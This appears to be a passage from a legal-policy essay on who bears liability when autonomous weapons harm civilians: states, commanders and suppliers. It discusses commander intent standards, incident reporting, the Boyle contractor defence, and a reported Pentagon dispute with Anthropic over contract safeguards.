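The state is responsible for violations by its armed forces and can't shift the blame to the software or the supplier. Its own test report would help show that it failed to take feasible precautions. It may owe compensation, although victims of war rarely find a court that can order a foreign state to pay.

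Assaad and Dorsey stress that the commander remains responsible however autonomous the weapon is. A war crimes conviction, though, would require proof of a mental element. Commanders can be guilty of failing to prevent crimes by their subordinates, but that doctrine fits badly here because the vehicle can't commit a crime. A prosecutor would more likely charge the commander with an unlawful attack. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians, while the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge. A signed copy of the conditions would be strong evidence that the commander knew the risk and ignored it, but weaker evidence that the commander knew civilians would die.

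If headquarters never passed on the conditions, the fault lies mainly with whoever withheld them. Units also need to share what they learn. In another of Kwik's examples, drones kill civilians because a pattern on local clothing confuses the AI when seen from one angle. The first platoon's strike may have been an accident, but other platoons could avoid repeating it if someone reported the cause. The Senate committee's proposed incident repository could help, provided that commanders see its reports.

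The supplier has no duty under Article 36, which binds states. But it often holds the most test data, and Goussac and Liivoja report that contracts and trade secrets can stop it from sharing them. American law gives suppliers a reason to disclose dangers they know about. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court recognised a defence for military contractors in a case about a marine who drowned because he couldn't open a helicopter's escape hatch. The defence applies if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers known to the supplier but not to the government. A supplier that hid the result about farmers would probably lose this defence.

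A supplier would find it difficult to forbid the dangerous use altogether, because a Pentagon policy requires vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic in February and March 2026, after the company refused to remove contract safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. A supplier that can't restrict how forces use its agent has more reason to document its red team's findings and keep proof that the government received them.
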